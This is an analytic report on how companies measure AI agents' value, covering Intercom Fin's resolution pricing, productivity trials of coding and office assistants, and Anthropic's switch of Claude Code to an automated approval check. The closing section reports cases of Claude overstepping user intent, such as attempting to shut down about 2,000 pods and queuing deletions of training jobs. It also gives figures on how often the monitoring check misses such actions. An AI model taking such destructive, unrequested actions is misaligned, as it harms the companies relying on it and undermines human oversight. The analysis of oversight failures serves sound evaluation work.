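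Intercom can charge a company for a conversation even if the customer asked for a person. A company can set Fin to collect some information before it transfers a customer. If the customer asks for a person but stops replying before providing that information, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved. For phone calls, Intercom counts an outcome when a caller asks a question and gets at least one answer before the call ends.

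The rule about returning customers corrects some errors, but it applies only when they return to the same conversation. If a customer starts a new chat or calls the company instead, the first conversation could still count as resolved.

Outsiders sometimes describe the measure as stricter than it is. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, states in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that users pay only when a customer confirms that the answer resolved the issue, but the measure also counts assumed resolutions.

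### One set of conversations, five rates

In an invented example, Fin takes part in 1,000 written conversations in a month:

- 200 customers confirm that the answer helped.
- 400 get an answer and leave without replying.
- 80 go through a process in which Fin does some of the work and then hands over to an employee, as the company instructed.
- 60 leave before Fin has given an answer.
- 260 ask for a person, or have a question that Fin can't answer.

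The company later calls the 400 silent customers and learns that Fin solved the problem for 280 of them. The other 120 gave up. The company can now calculate several rates:

| What the company counts | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed resolutions | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Problems that Fin solved alone | 480 of 1,000 | 48% |
| Confirmed and assumed resolutions | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
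| The same, without customers who left before an answer | 600 of 940 | 64% |
| All outcomes that Intercom charges for | 680 of 1,000 | 68% |

Each number is correct under its own definition, and Fin behaved identically in every row. The strictest definition undercounts resolutions because many satisfied customers never reply. The usual definition overstates the resolution rate by 12 percentage points, but a real company would learn this only by contacting the customers who had stopped replying.

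The rate can also fall when service improves. Suppose the company adds a prominent button for reaching a person, and 100 of the 120 customers who had given up use it. Fin's resolution rate drops from 60% to 50%, although 100 more people get help. A manager with a target for the resolution rate would have a reason to hide the button. The metric creates this incentive even though Intercom itself recommends rules that pass frustrated customers to employees.

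The same problem affects comparisons with people. In *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, Intercom cites its own studies to claim that human agents resolve 65% of conversations, but doesn't describe how it measured this. If employees mostly receive the cases that Fin couldn't handle, an AI agent that resolves 76% of its conversations could still do worse than a person on the same case.

### From resolutions to outcomes

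On March 12, 2026, Intercom began charging for "outcomes", a category that includes resolutions and some handoffs to employees. The handoff has to be part of a Procedure, Intercom's name for a multi-step process designed by the company using Fin. If the company instructs Fin to collect details of a billing dispute and then transfer it to the billing team, Intercom charges for a successful transfer. It doesn't charge if Fin hands over the conversation because it can't answer or because the customer asked for a person.

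Intercom charges $0.99 for a resolution or a Procedure handoff. For sales conversations, it charges $9.99 when Fin qualifies a potential buyer under the company's criteria and $0.99 when Fin disqualifies one. It charges at most once per conversation. In the invented example, the monthly bill rises from $594 for 600 resolutions to $673.20 for 680 outcomes. Intercom left its definition of the resolution rate unchanged, so the handoffs raise the bill without raising the advertised rate.

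Darragh Curran, Intercom's chief technology officer, defended the change in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). Some customers wanted Fin to handle subscription changes and transaction disputes, which can involve changing records in other systems, but their policies required an employee to confirm the result. Under the old rule, Intercom earned nothing from those conversations, no matter how much of the work Fin had done. Curran argued that full automation isn't always appropriate and that a planned handoff can be the right result.

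The old rule gave Intercom a financial reason to prefer full autonomy, because it got paid only if no employee took part. Under the new one, it earns the same $0.99 if the company keeps a person in charge of the final step. For risky actions, that improves the vendor's incentives, even though the company now pays for both the agent and the employee in the same conversation, and "outcome" is a weaker measure of whether customers got what they needed.

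### The risk that outcome pricing moves to the vendor

Intercom's main argument for its pricing is that it ties the vendor's income to the agent's performance. A company pays little for Fin if it resolves few queries, whereas buyers of ordinary software pay even if it turns out to be useless. However, when Intercom sells Fin for use with other companies' help desk software, it requires a minimum commitment of 50 resolutions a month, and unused ones expire.

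Intercom took a risk at the start. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, report that it charged $0.99 for each resolution while expecting each to cost $1.21. The agent later became profitable. Rike and Buchanan also cite a 2026 survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. Zendesk, one of Intercom's main competitors, announced its own outcome-based plans in November 2026.

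Intercom also offers new customers a refund of up to $1 million of their spending on Fin if they are dissatisfied within 90 days and have used it for at least 250 paid conversations. For certain customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month, it promises to pay $1 million if the resolution rate doesn't reach 65%. At list price, a customer with 250,000 conversations and a 65% rate would pay about $161,000 a month, so the promised payment equals roughly six months of fees. Whether Intercom owes that payment depends on its own definition of a resolution.

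All of these arrangements protect the buyer against an agent that resolves too few conversations, but much less against one that gives a harmful answer. Intercom may lose its $0.99 fee if the customer comes back to complain, while the buyer has to deal with the harm.

Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025), which predate the sale to Salesforce, generally limit each side's liability to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. They also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. A company that spent $10,000 a month could therefore generally recover at most $120,000. In its *Additional Product Terms*, Intercom gives no warranty or indemnity for Fin's answers and tells customers not to rely on them without an independent check, such as human review.

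The 2025 terms also forbid customers from publishing information about how Intercom's services perform, and the limit on liability doesn't apply to a breach of this rule. In principle, a customer could owe more for publishing Fin's error rate than Intercom would owe for the errors. Buyers will therefore find mostly results that Intercom has published or approved.

### What one wrong answer costs

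*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, gives an idea of the cost of a typical mistake. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because its actual policy excluded completed trips. The chatbot's reply had linked to that policy.

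Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the information its chatbot had given. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, which covered C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

Under rules like Intercom's, the conversation would probably have counted as a resolution, because Moffatt received a clear answer, acted on it, and had no reason to ask for more help until the airline refused the claim. Even a customer who replies "that helped" can confirm only that the answer sounded right.

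A company can afford a fair number of mistakes of this size. Suppose an AI agent saves $4 per conversation, in Canadian dollars. The break-even probability is then:

4 / 812.02 ≈ 0.0049, or about 1 in 203

If one conversation in 1,000 led to such a loss, the expected loss would be about 81 cents per conversation, and the company would still gain $3.19. This estimate leaves out legal work, bad publicity and customers who never return, but most people who receive a wrong answer don't go to a tribunal. For ordinary questions about fares and deliveries, it can be reasonable to let an agent answer alone despite occasional mistakes. At one failure per 1,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 would contain about ten, so a company that checked the answers could estimate the risk before expanding the agent's role.

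The calculation changes if an agent repeats a mistake. An agent that misreads a policy could misinform every customer who asks about it, whereas an employee who misreads it misinforms only the customers they talk to. If 5,000 customers relied on the same wrong answer and lost $650 each, they would lose $3.25 million in total. An average taken before the policy changed would not reflect this risk.

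A single answer can also do a lot of harm. A customer might follow bad advice about a medicine or miss an insurance claim deadline, or an agent might reveal one customer's personal data to another. The potential harm is greater when the agent can act on accounts, because a mistaken cancellation or refund takes effect before anyone can question it. A company can still let Fin answer delivery questions alone and require an employee to confirm account changes, which costs $0.99 plus the employee's time.

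## Time saved as users report it and as experiments measure it

Hours saved appeals to buyers as a metric because it converts easily into money. If 1,000 employees each save an hour a day at $40 an hour, their employer appears to gain $40,000 a day. But timing the same work with and without AI is difficult, so many of the figures vendors advertise are employees' own estimates.

### OpenAI's survey of business users

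A widely reported figure comes from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which draws partly on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations, said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes per "active day". Data scientists, engineers and communications staff reported 60 to 80 minutes.

Workers in the survey estimated their own savings. OpenAI's charts group the answers into bands of hours saved per week: none, under 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 10, and more than 10. The report doesn't include the exact question, the response rate, or an explanation of how the weekly answers relate to the daily figure. The bands are so wide that the whole published daily range fits inside one of them, since 2 to 5 hours over a five-day week is 24 to 60 minutes a day.

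An active day is presumably a day on which someone uses the product. A person who saves 50 minutes on each of two active days a week saves an average of 20 minutes per working day. OpenAI's list of key findings omits the word "active", and so does the headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025).

OpenAI also found that workers who reported saving more than 10 hours a week used eight times as many credits, its unit of paid usage, as those who reported saving nothing. Heavy use may save more time, but people whose work suits AI would also use it more, and enthusiasts may give higher estimates. The survey had no comparison group that could separate these explanations.

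OpenAI expects companies to move from "asking models for outputs to delegating complex, multi-step workflows", but the survey gives little support for that move. An employee who saves 50 minutes by editing ChatGPT's drafts has learned something about drafts that a person reads, but not much about how well ChatGPT would do if nobody read its work.

### Programmers with and without AI

Software development has better evidence because researchers have run randomized experiments. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells the Copilot coding assistant, published one of the first in 2023. Programmers had to write a small web server in JavaScript, and *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) recounts that those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. At that rate, a one-hour task takes about 27 minutes.

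Later field experiments covered 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. If they worked the same hours, each task took about 21% less time, well under half the saving on the web server task. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers got most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code well got little or none. These experiments tested tools that suggest code or answer questions. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that none of the productivity studies it reviews examined agents, which can work through a whole task.

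*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. The participants were 16 senior developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models. Because each developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers couldn't have produced the result.

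Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists possible reasons for the slowdown, including that the developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its work.

The trial was small, and its setting was hard for AI because the projects were large and mature and the developers knew them so well that an assistant could add little. A newcomer to the same code might have gained a lot. For a buyer of AI, the gap between belief and measurement matters more than the measured effect itself, because it shows that experienced professionals can get even the direction of the effect wrong. The freelancers in Bono and Xu's trial of Security Copilot also overestimated their savings, although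 they did save time.

### METR's second trial and the current estimate

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
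| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove others away. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

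Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of a real gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and an agent saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

Task times were also hard to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Bowley (2026) complained in *METR's developer productivity research* that some online posts nevertheless presented the trial as proof of an 18% gain.

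*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected to finish substantially faster with AI. The developers' expectations were therefore somewhat informative, which also supports METR's concern about the tasks that developers withheld.

The measured average speedup is modest and probably an underestimate, though the true effect could still be zero. The 19% slowdown is valid for the developers and tools of early 2025, but buyers shouldn't apply it to current agents, which are far more capable. No later randomized trial appears to have produced a reliable figure for these agents.

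More recent evidence is mostly surveys and counts of output. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. The difference is plausible if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

Anthropic reported a rise in merged pull requests (accepted code changes) among its own engineers. Such counts don't rely on memory, but they don't show whether the extra changes were useful. *Evolving with AI* (2026) has a similar limitation. In its survey, 82.3% of developers said AI had made them more productive, and activity logs showed that AI users' typing had increased more than non-users', but the extra typing may not have meant that they achieved more.

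Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, with a single study typically using five. They concluded that the assistants can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't justify a simple, universal claim. A vendor can usually find a favorable measure among so many.

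### Copilot in the British government

Several government trials have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. In one, 20,000 British government employees in 12 organizations received it for the last three months of 2024. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

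The 26 minutes come from a survey near the end of the trial. Users picked a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service used the middle of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes and averaged the results. Only 7,115 people responded, and they were keener than the whole group: only 2% had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of license holders were inactive in a typical month. Assuming that everyone else saved nothing, which is too harsh, would lower the average to about nine minutes. The trial also couldn't establish what people did with the time they saved.

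Microsoft has used the result in its marketing. Its *AI Data Drop* describes it fairly, as what employees reported in a "user perception study", and adds that nine of the 12 departments kept their licenses. A Microsoft news article instead presents the 26 minutes as something the trial "found".

The Department for Business and Trade, which took part with 1,000 licenses, examined the savings more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 users kept a diary of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they estimated it would have taken without. The evaluators then adjusted the savings, counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the user hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

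They also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do short assigned tasks. Another analyst scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Hours saved per task in diaries | After adjustment | Observed minutes with and without Copilot | Accuracy with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing research or reports | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12.6 and 41.6 | 4.0 and 2.5 |
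| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 | 25.0 and 20.6 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 and 18.5 | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.5 and 7.7 | 4.3 and 4.0 |

The observed Copilot users were much better at summarizing, but they were slower and less accurate at data analysis, even though the diaries recorded a saving of two hours per task for that work. They finished presentations almost eight minutes sooner but with far worse accuracy, and a survey that asked only about time would count that as a success. Only 11 people took part in the observed tasks, so differences in individual skill could explain any of these results.

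The adjustment may be too severe, because it treats every extra task as worthless. An analysis that nobody had time to produce before Copilot may be valuable. The true benefit of such tasks probably lies between the values in the two diary columns.

The department found no robust evidence that the savings had raised productivity, but this wasn't a key aim and it collected little data on the question. Some users said they spent the time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in the users' productivity.

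Two other departments used comparison groups or random allocation. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users, adjusted for differences such as job type and attitude to AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. Staff had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so selection may still have affected the estimate. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, allocated 3,000 licenses at random. After adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey, it estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a day, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

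The estimates drop from 26 minutes to 19 and then 12 as the methods become more careful. Differences between the departments may account for part of the drop, and all three figures still depend on what employees reported.

Large purchases have followed such trials. In 2025, HMRC began a rollout of up to 50,000 licenses after a pilot that projected savings of two million hours a year (Horton, 2025, *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*). That projection was modest, at less than an hour a week for each of 50,000 people. NHS England based its case on a higher number, extending Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial that reported savings of 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). Even if the real saving is only 12 minutes a day, or about an hour a week, the purchase could be sensible. At $40 an hour, that is worth about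 $1,800 over 45 working weeks, which may well exceed the cost of a license.

### Time spent checking

A time saving can be gross or net. If an agent drafts a report in two minutes that would have taken an employee an hour, the gross saving is 58 minutes. If the employee then spends 25 minutes checking and correcting it, the net saving is 33 minutes.

Glean, which sells AI tools for searching and using a company's internal information, surveyed 6,000 office workers in the US, Britain and Australia in December and January. They said AI saved them 11 hours a week, but they also spent 6.4 hours supplying the AI with information, checking its output and fixing its mistakes, which Glean's *Workers say AI saves 11 hours a week* calls "botsitting." Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes 2.3 of those 6.4 hours to supplying information and 2.2 to supervising output.

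The net saving is 4.6 hours if the 11 hours are gross, but 11 hours if workers had already subtracted the extra work when they answered. Glean also has an interest in the result, since it sells a product meant to give AI the company information it lacks.

AI sometimes reduces the time spent checking. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, users spent less time checking emails in 51% of cases when Copilot had helped write them, but checking presentations and code took longer in about 30% of cases.

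An employee can also raise the net saving by checking less. By Glean's figures, someone who gave up the 2.2 hours of supervision would raise the net saving from 4.6 hours to 6.8 without any improvement in the AI. Glean warns that some workers do stop checking outputs and sources, according to HR Dive. A manager who sees only the hours saved can't tell a more reliable agent from a less careful employee. If the manager then gives the agent more autonomy because of those hours, they may remove a formal approval step that had already stopped working.

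### Speed and stability in software delivery

Faster programming can also create work for people other than the programmer. DORA, a Google research program that surveys software teams, therefore measures both the speed and the stability of software delivery. Its speed measures include how often a team releases changes and how long a change takes to reach users. Its stability measures include the share of releases that cause a failure and how much unplanned work goes into repairing earlier releases.

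Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools* that DORA's 2025 survey linked AI adoption to both faster delivery and greater instability. This is a correlation, and teams that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks in other ways. Still, buyers have reason to ask for figures on both delivery speed and instability.

In a hypothetical example, a team makes 100 releases a month and 5% of them fail. With AI, it makes 130 releases and 7% fail. The team advertises a 30% increase in releases, but its failures rise by 82%, from 5 a month to about 9. If each successful release is worth $1,000 and each failure costs $2,000, the team's monthly net value rises from $85,000 to about $103,000. With the same releases but a cost of $10,000 per failure, it falls from $45,000 to about $30,000.

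Data from software teams' own systems suggest that the problem may have grown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. Faros sells software that tracks such problems. The review is also not fully dependable, since it describes METR's estimate for returning developers as essentially unchanged, although that estimate went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup.

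A rise in incidents doesn't necessarily mean a matching rise in disasters. Most release failures are small, and a team can reverse them within minutes. DORA's measures count a broken button and a deleted customer database as one failure each, so even a company that tracks stability needs a separate estimate of its worst losses.

### Two different errors

A company can overestimate the time an agent saves, or fail to account for the expected loss from the agent's failures. A better experiment corrects only the first error, because it is usually still far too short to measure how likely rare failures are.

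In the earlier invented example, an agent saves six minutes a task, worth $4, but its failures cost an expected $5 a task. If the six minutes came from employees' reports and a randomized trial finds only three, a company that ignores failures lowers its estimate of the agent's value from $4 a task to $2. It still buys the agent and loses $3 a task. If the trial confirms the six minutes, the company's figure for the saving is accurate, but it still loses $1 a task.

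Large enough savings can outweigh the losses from rare failures. If the agent really saved 12 minutes a task, worth $8, and the expected loss from failures was $5 a task, the company would gain an average of $3 a task. But even a careful measurement of the time saved can't show this without an estimate of the expected loss.

Speed can also increase the yearly risk. If employees use the time they save to give the agent 200,000 tasks a year instead of 100,000, the chance of at least one such failure that year rises from about 10% to 18%, even though each task is as safe as before.

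Companies are more likely to discover that they overestimated the savings than that they omitted the cost of failures, which can go unnoticed for years and then arrive all at once. When savings are overestimated, the shortfall eventually shows up in the company's results. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), Brian Elliott of the consulting firm Charter describes companies whose employees report productivity gains that the company as a whole doesn't see.

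Some companies do think about such costs in advance. Rob Hornby, who helps lead the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that businesses that think they might be liable for an agent's mistakes are "just stopping the activity". They avoid the loss but also give up the savings, and without an estimate of the expected loss they can't tell which is larger.

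## Claude Code's change to automatic approval

The vendor sometimes decides how much autonomy a company's agents have by changing a default setting, as Anthropic did in August 2026 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic also published the productivity and safety figures it relied on.

### The old default and the new one

Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands, which can do almost anything the programmer's own account can do, including deleting files or changing a company's live systems. Under the old default, now called Manual mode, Claude Code asked the user before most actions that changed files, ran commands or reached the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 post that introduced the alternative, called the old setting "a safe default" but noted that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

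In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and lets most of them through. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this review is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

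Anthropic announced the new default on August 7. From August 14, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to switch them to the new default within about a month. On September 19, Anthropic stopped charging these customers for the check by default (Anthropic, 2026), which removed one reason to avoid it.

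Enterprise customers now get auto mode by default too. According to Anthropic's current documentation, from version 2.1.283, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider. The change had taken effect by September 28, when Aleinikov (2026) described it in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

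Any customer can opt out of auto mode. A user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut or set a different default, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for the whole organization. Defaults that users or administrators had already set stayed in place, although some users saw a prompt inviting them to switch. When auto mode first appeared in March, a Team administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Since August, an administrator who objects has had to turn it off.

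In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026), who chose auto mode in June, saw the new default differently because it also applies to people who never thought about the choice. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, complained that teams that updated had "quietly loosened" their safety without anyone signing off. "Quietly" is a little unfair, since Anthropic announced the change and Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts in the new mode. But the programmer who sees that notice may not be the person who approved the tool on the understanding that people would confirm its actions.

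### A 25% increase in pull requests

Anthropic's main productivity claim is that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The announcement doesn't give a sample size, time period or margin of error, or describe the comparison group.

Some gain is likely, because an agent that waits for approval while its user is away produces nothing. But most of the users behind the figure had to turn auto mode on or work for a company that did, and experienced users were probably more likely to want it. Suppose experienced users ship ten pull requests a week and new users ship five, whichever mode they use. If half of auto mode users are experienced but only a fifth of the others are, auto mode users average 7.5 pull requests and the others average 6, a 25% difference even though the mode has no effect.

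Anthropic could probably make a better estimate by now. It switched Team customers in August and Enterprise customers some weeks later, so it could compare the two groups' changes in output during those weeks, much as Microsoft's researchers compared adopters and non-adopters of Security Copilot.

The number of pull requests also measures output rather than value. One pull request may fix a serious fault while another corrects a spelling mistake, and a programmer can split one change into three. More pull requests mean more reviewing. If a team goes from 40 pull requests a week to 50 and each takes half an hour to review, the reviewers need another five hours a week.

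Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This increase follows almost automatically from removing the approval prompts, since every prompt was an interruption. The figure measures how much autonomy the agent has, so a buyer can't use it as evidence that the autonomy is worthwhile.

The customers in Anthropic's announcement mostly moved human review to the end of the work. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has pull requests ready for review by morning. Reviewing finished code can stop a bad change before release, but it can't prevent an agent from deleting a database overnight.

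### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic begins its safety argument by taking this as a sign that many were clicking without reading. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the rate at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of 100 proposed commands are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they read some things carefully. But a plan describes what Claude intends to build, and a user may reject it simply because they prefer another design.

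Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Auto mode adds protection for people who had already stopped reviewing commands, if they switch to it.

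### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic also measured how often people stop a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session in a test environment, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

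The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's published counts are enough to fill in every combination:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check let it through | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The difference is far too large to be chance. This kind of human review would also add little to the check. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through (bottom row), so using both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

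The testers, though, weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the data. A programmer with access to an employer's customer records has more reason to read a prompt. On the other hand, the testers saw prompts for a single session, while employees see them for months. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

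The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the check to recognize than the mistakes an agent makes while trying to help. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions by Claude that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since improved the check, so the March figure may be out of date.

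In the March evaluation, the automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude at Anthropic. This rate matters because a check could achieve a high score by blocking nearly everything.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's evidence from actual use comes from May and June 2026. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. One scale measured the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a live database rated 7 and irreversible harm to a whole company rated 10. Another measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

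Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People had therefore let some very damaging actions through, which is evidence that manual approval fails outside the laboratory too.

But these are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't give the share of all sessions that the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones:

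- Manual approval: 6.3% of 1,000 = 63 sessions with serious harm
- Auto mode: 2.4% of 3,000 = 72 sessions with serious harm

In this invented case, auto mode has more serious harm per session, even though a smaller percentage of its flagged sessions involve serious harm. It is just as possible that auto mode has less. If the systems flagged both kinds of session equally often, auto mode would have had less than half as much serious harm per session, at least among the cases they detected. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of sessions and flags for each mode.

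Users had also chosen their own mode. Since March, Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes work themselves. Those who followed the advice did their riskiest work in Manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode users may also have been more experienced, which would have the same effect.

Grading by a model lets Anthropic examine many sessions, but the grader had to determine whether the user had asked for a harmful action. In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A grader with a similar weakness would count some unrequested harm as requested, and it might do so more often in auto mode sessions, because the check lets such actions through. Human reviewers could test this by grading a sample without knowing which mode each session had used.

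### Habitual clicking and careful review

Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. That comparison is reasonable for choosing a default, since most people who keep a default are average users, but it doesn't show that auto mode is safer than having a person read each command. Anthropic acknowledged in its March article that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

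The invented example from the beginning shows how much the comparison matters. An agent saves $4 a task and has an expected loss of $5 a task if nobody reviews its work. Careful review costs $2. Suppose that habitual clicking takes 18 seconds a task, or 20 cents, that a careful reviewer stops 95% of catastrophic mistakes, and that the rates from Anthropic's test apply to the others:

| Who reviews the agent's actions | Mistakes stopped | Cost of review | Remaining expected loss | Net result per task |
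|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $0.00 | $5.00 | −$1.00 |
| A person clicking out of habit | 13.6% | $0.20 | $4.32 | −$0.52 |
| A careful person | 95% | $2.00 | $0.25 | +$1.75 |
| The automated check | 89% | $0.00 | $0.55 | +$3.45 |

Here the automated check makes an unprofitable agent profitable and even beats careful review, because it requires almost nothing from the user. This is a strong argument for Anthropic's decision. Greater use of the agent also wouldn't easily cancel the benefit. The testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the total harm matched that of users approving commands out of habit.

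Careful review becomes the better choice when more is at stake. It stops another 6% of the mistakes for $2, so it is worth the money once the expected loss without review exceeds about $33 a task. If a failure costs $5 million, the expected loss reaches that level when the chance of failure is about 1 in 150,000. A command that changes a live customer database could easily be that risky, but an edit to a test file wouldn't be. If the expected loss without review exceeds $40 a task, the company would be better off not using the agent, even with careful review.

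The weakest assumption in the table is that the 89% figure applies to catastrophic mistakes. Anthropic tested how well the check recognized dangerous commands in general, and the most damaging failure may be unusual.

During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check blocked the commands before they ran. Anthropic's announcement describes three cases like this as successes for the check, but it includes no comparable list of dangerous actions that the check missed.

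The arithmetic is consistent with Anthropic's recommendation that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

A company can write rules that make Claude Code ask a person before running certain commands, even in auto mode, or that forbid those commands in every mode. Ganglani likewise recommends using enforced rules, instead of instructions to the agent, to prevent anything that must never happen. But someone has to decide in advance which commands are dangerous enough to restrict, and a company that accepts the default hasn't done this.

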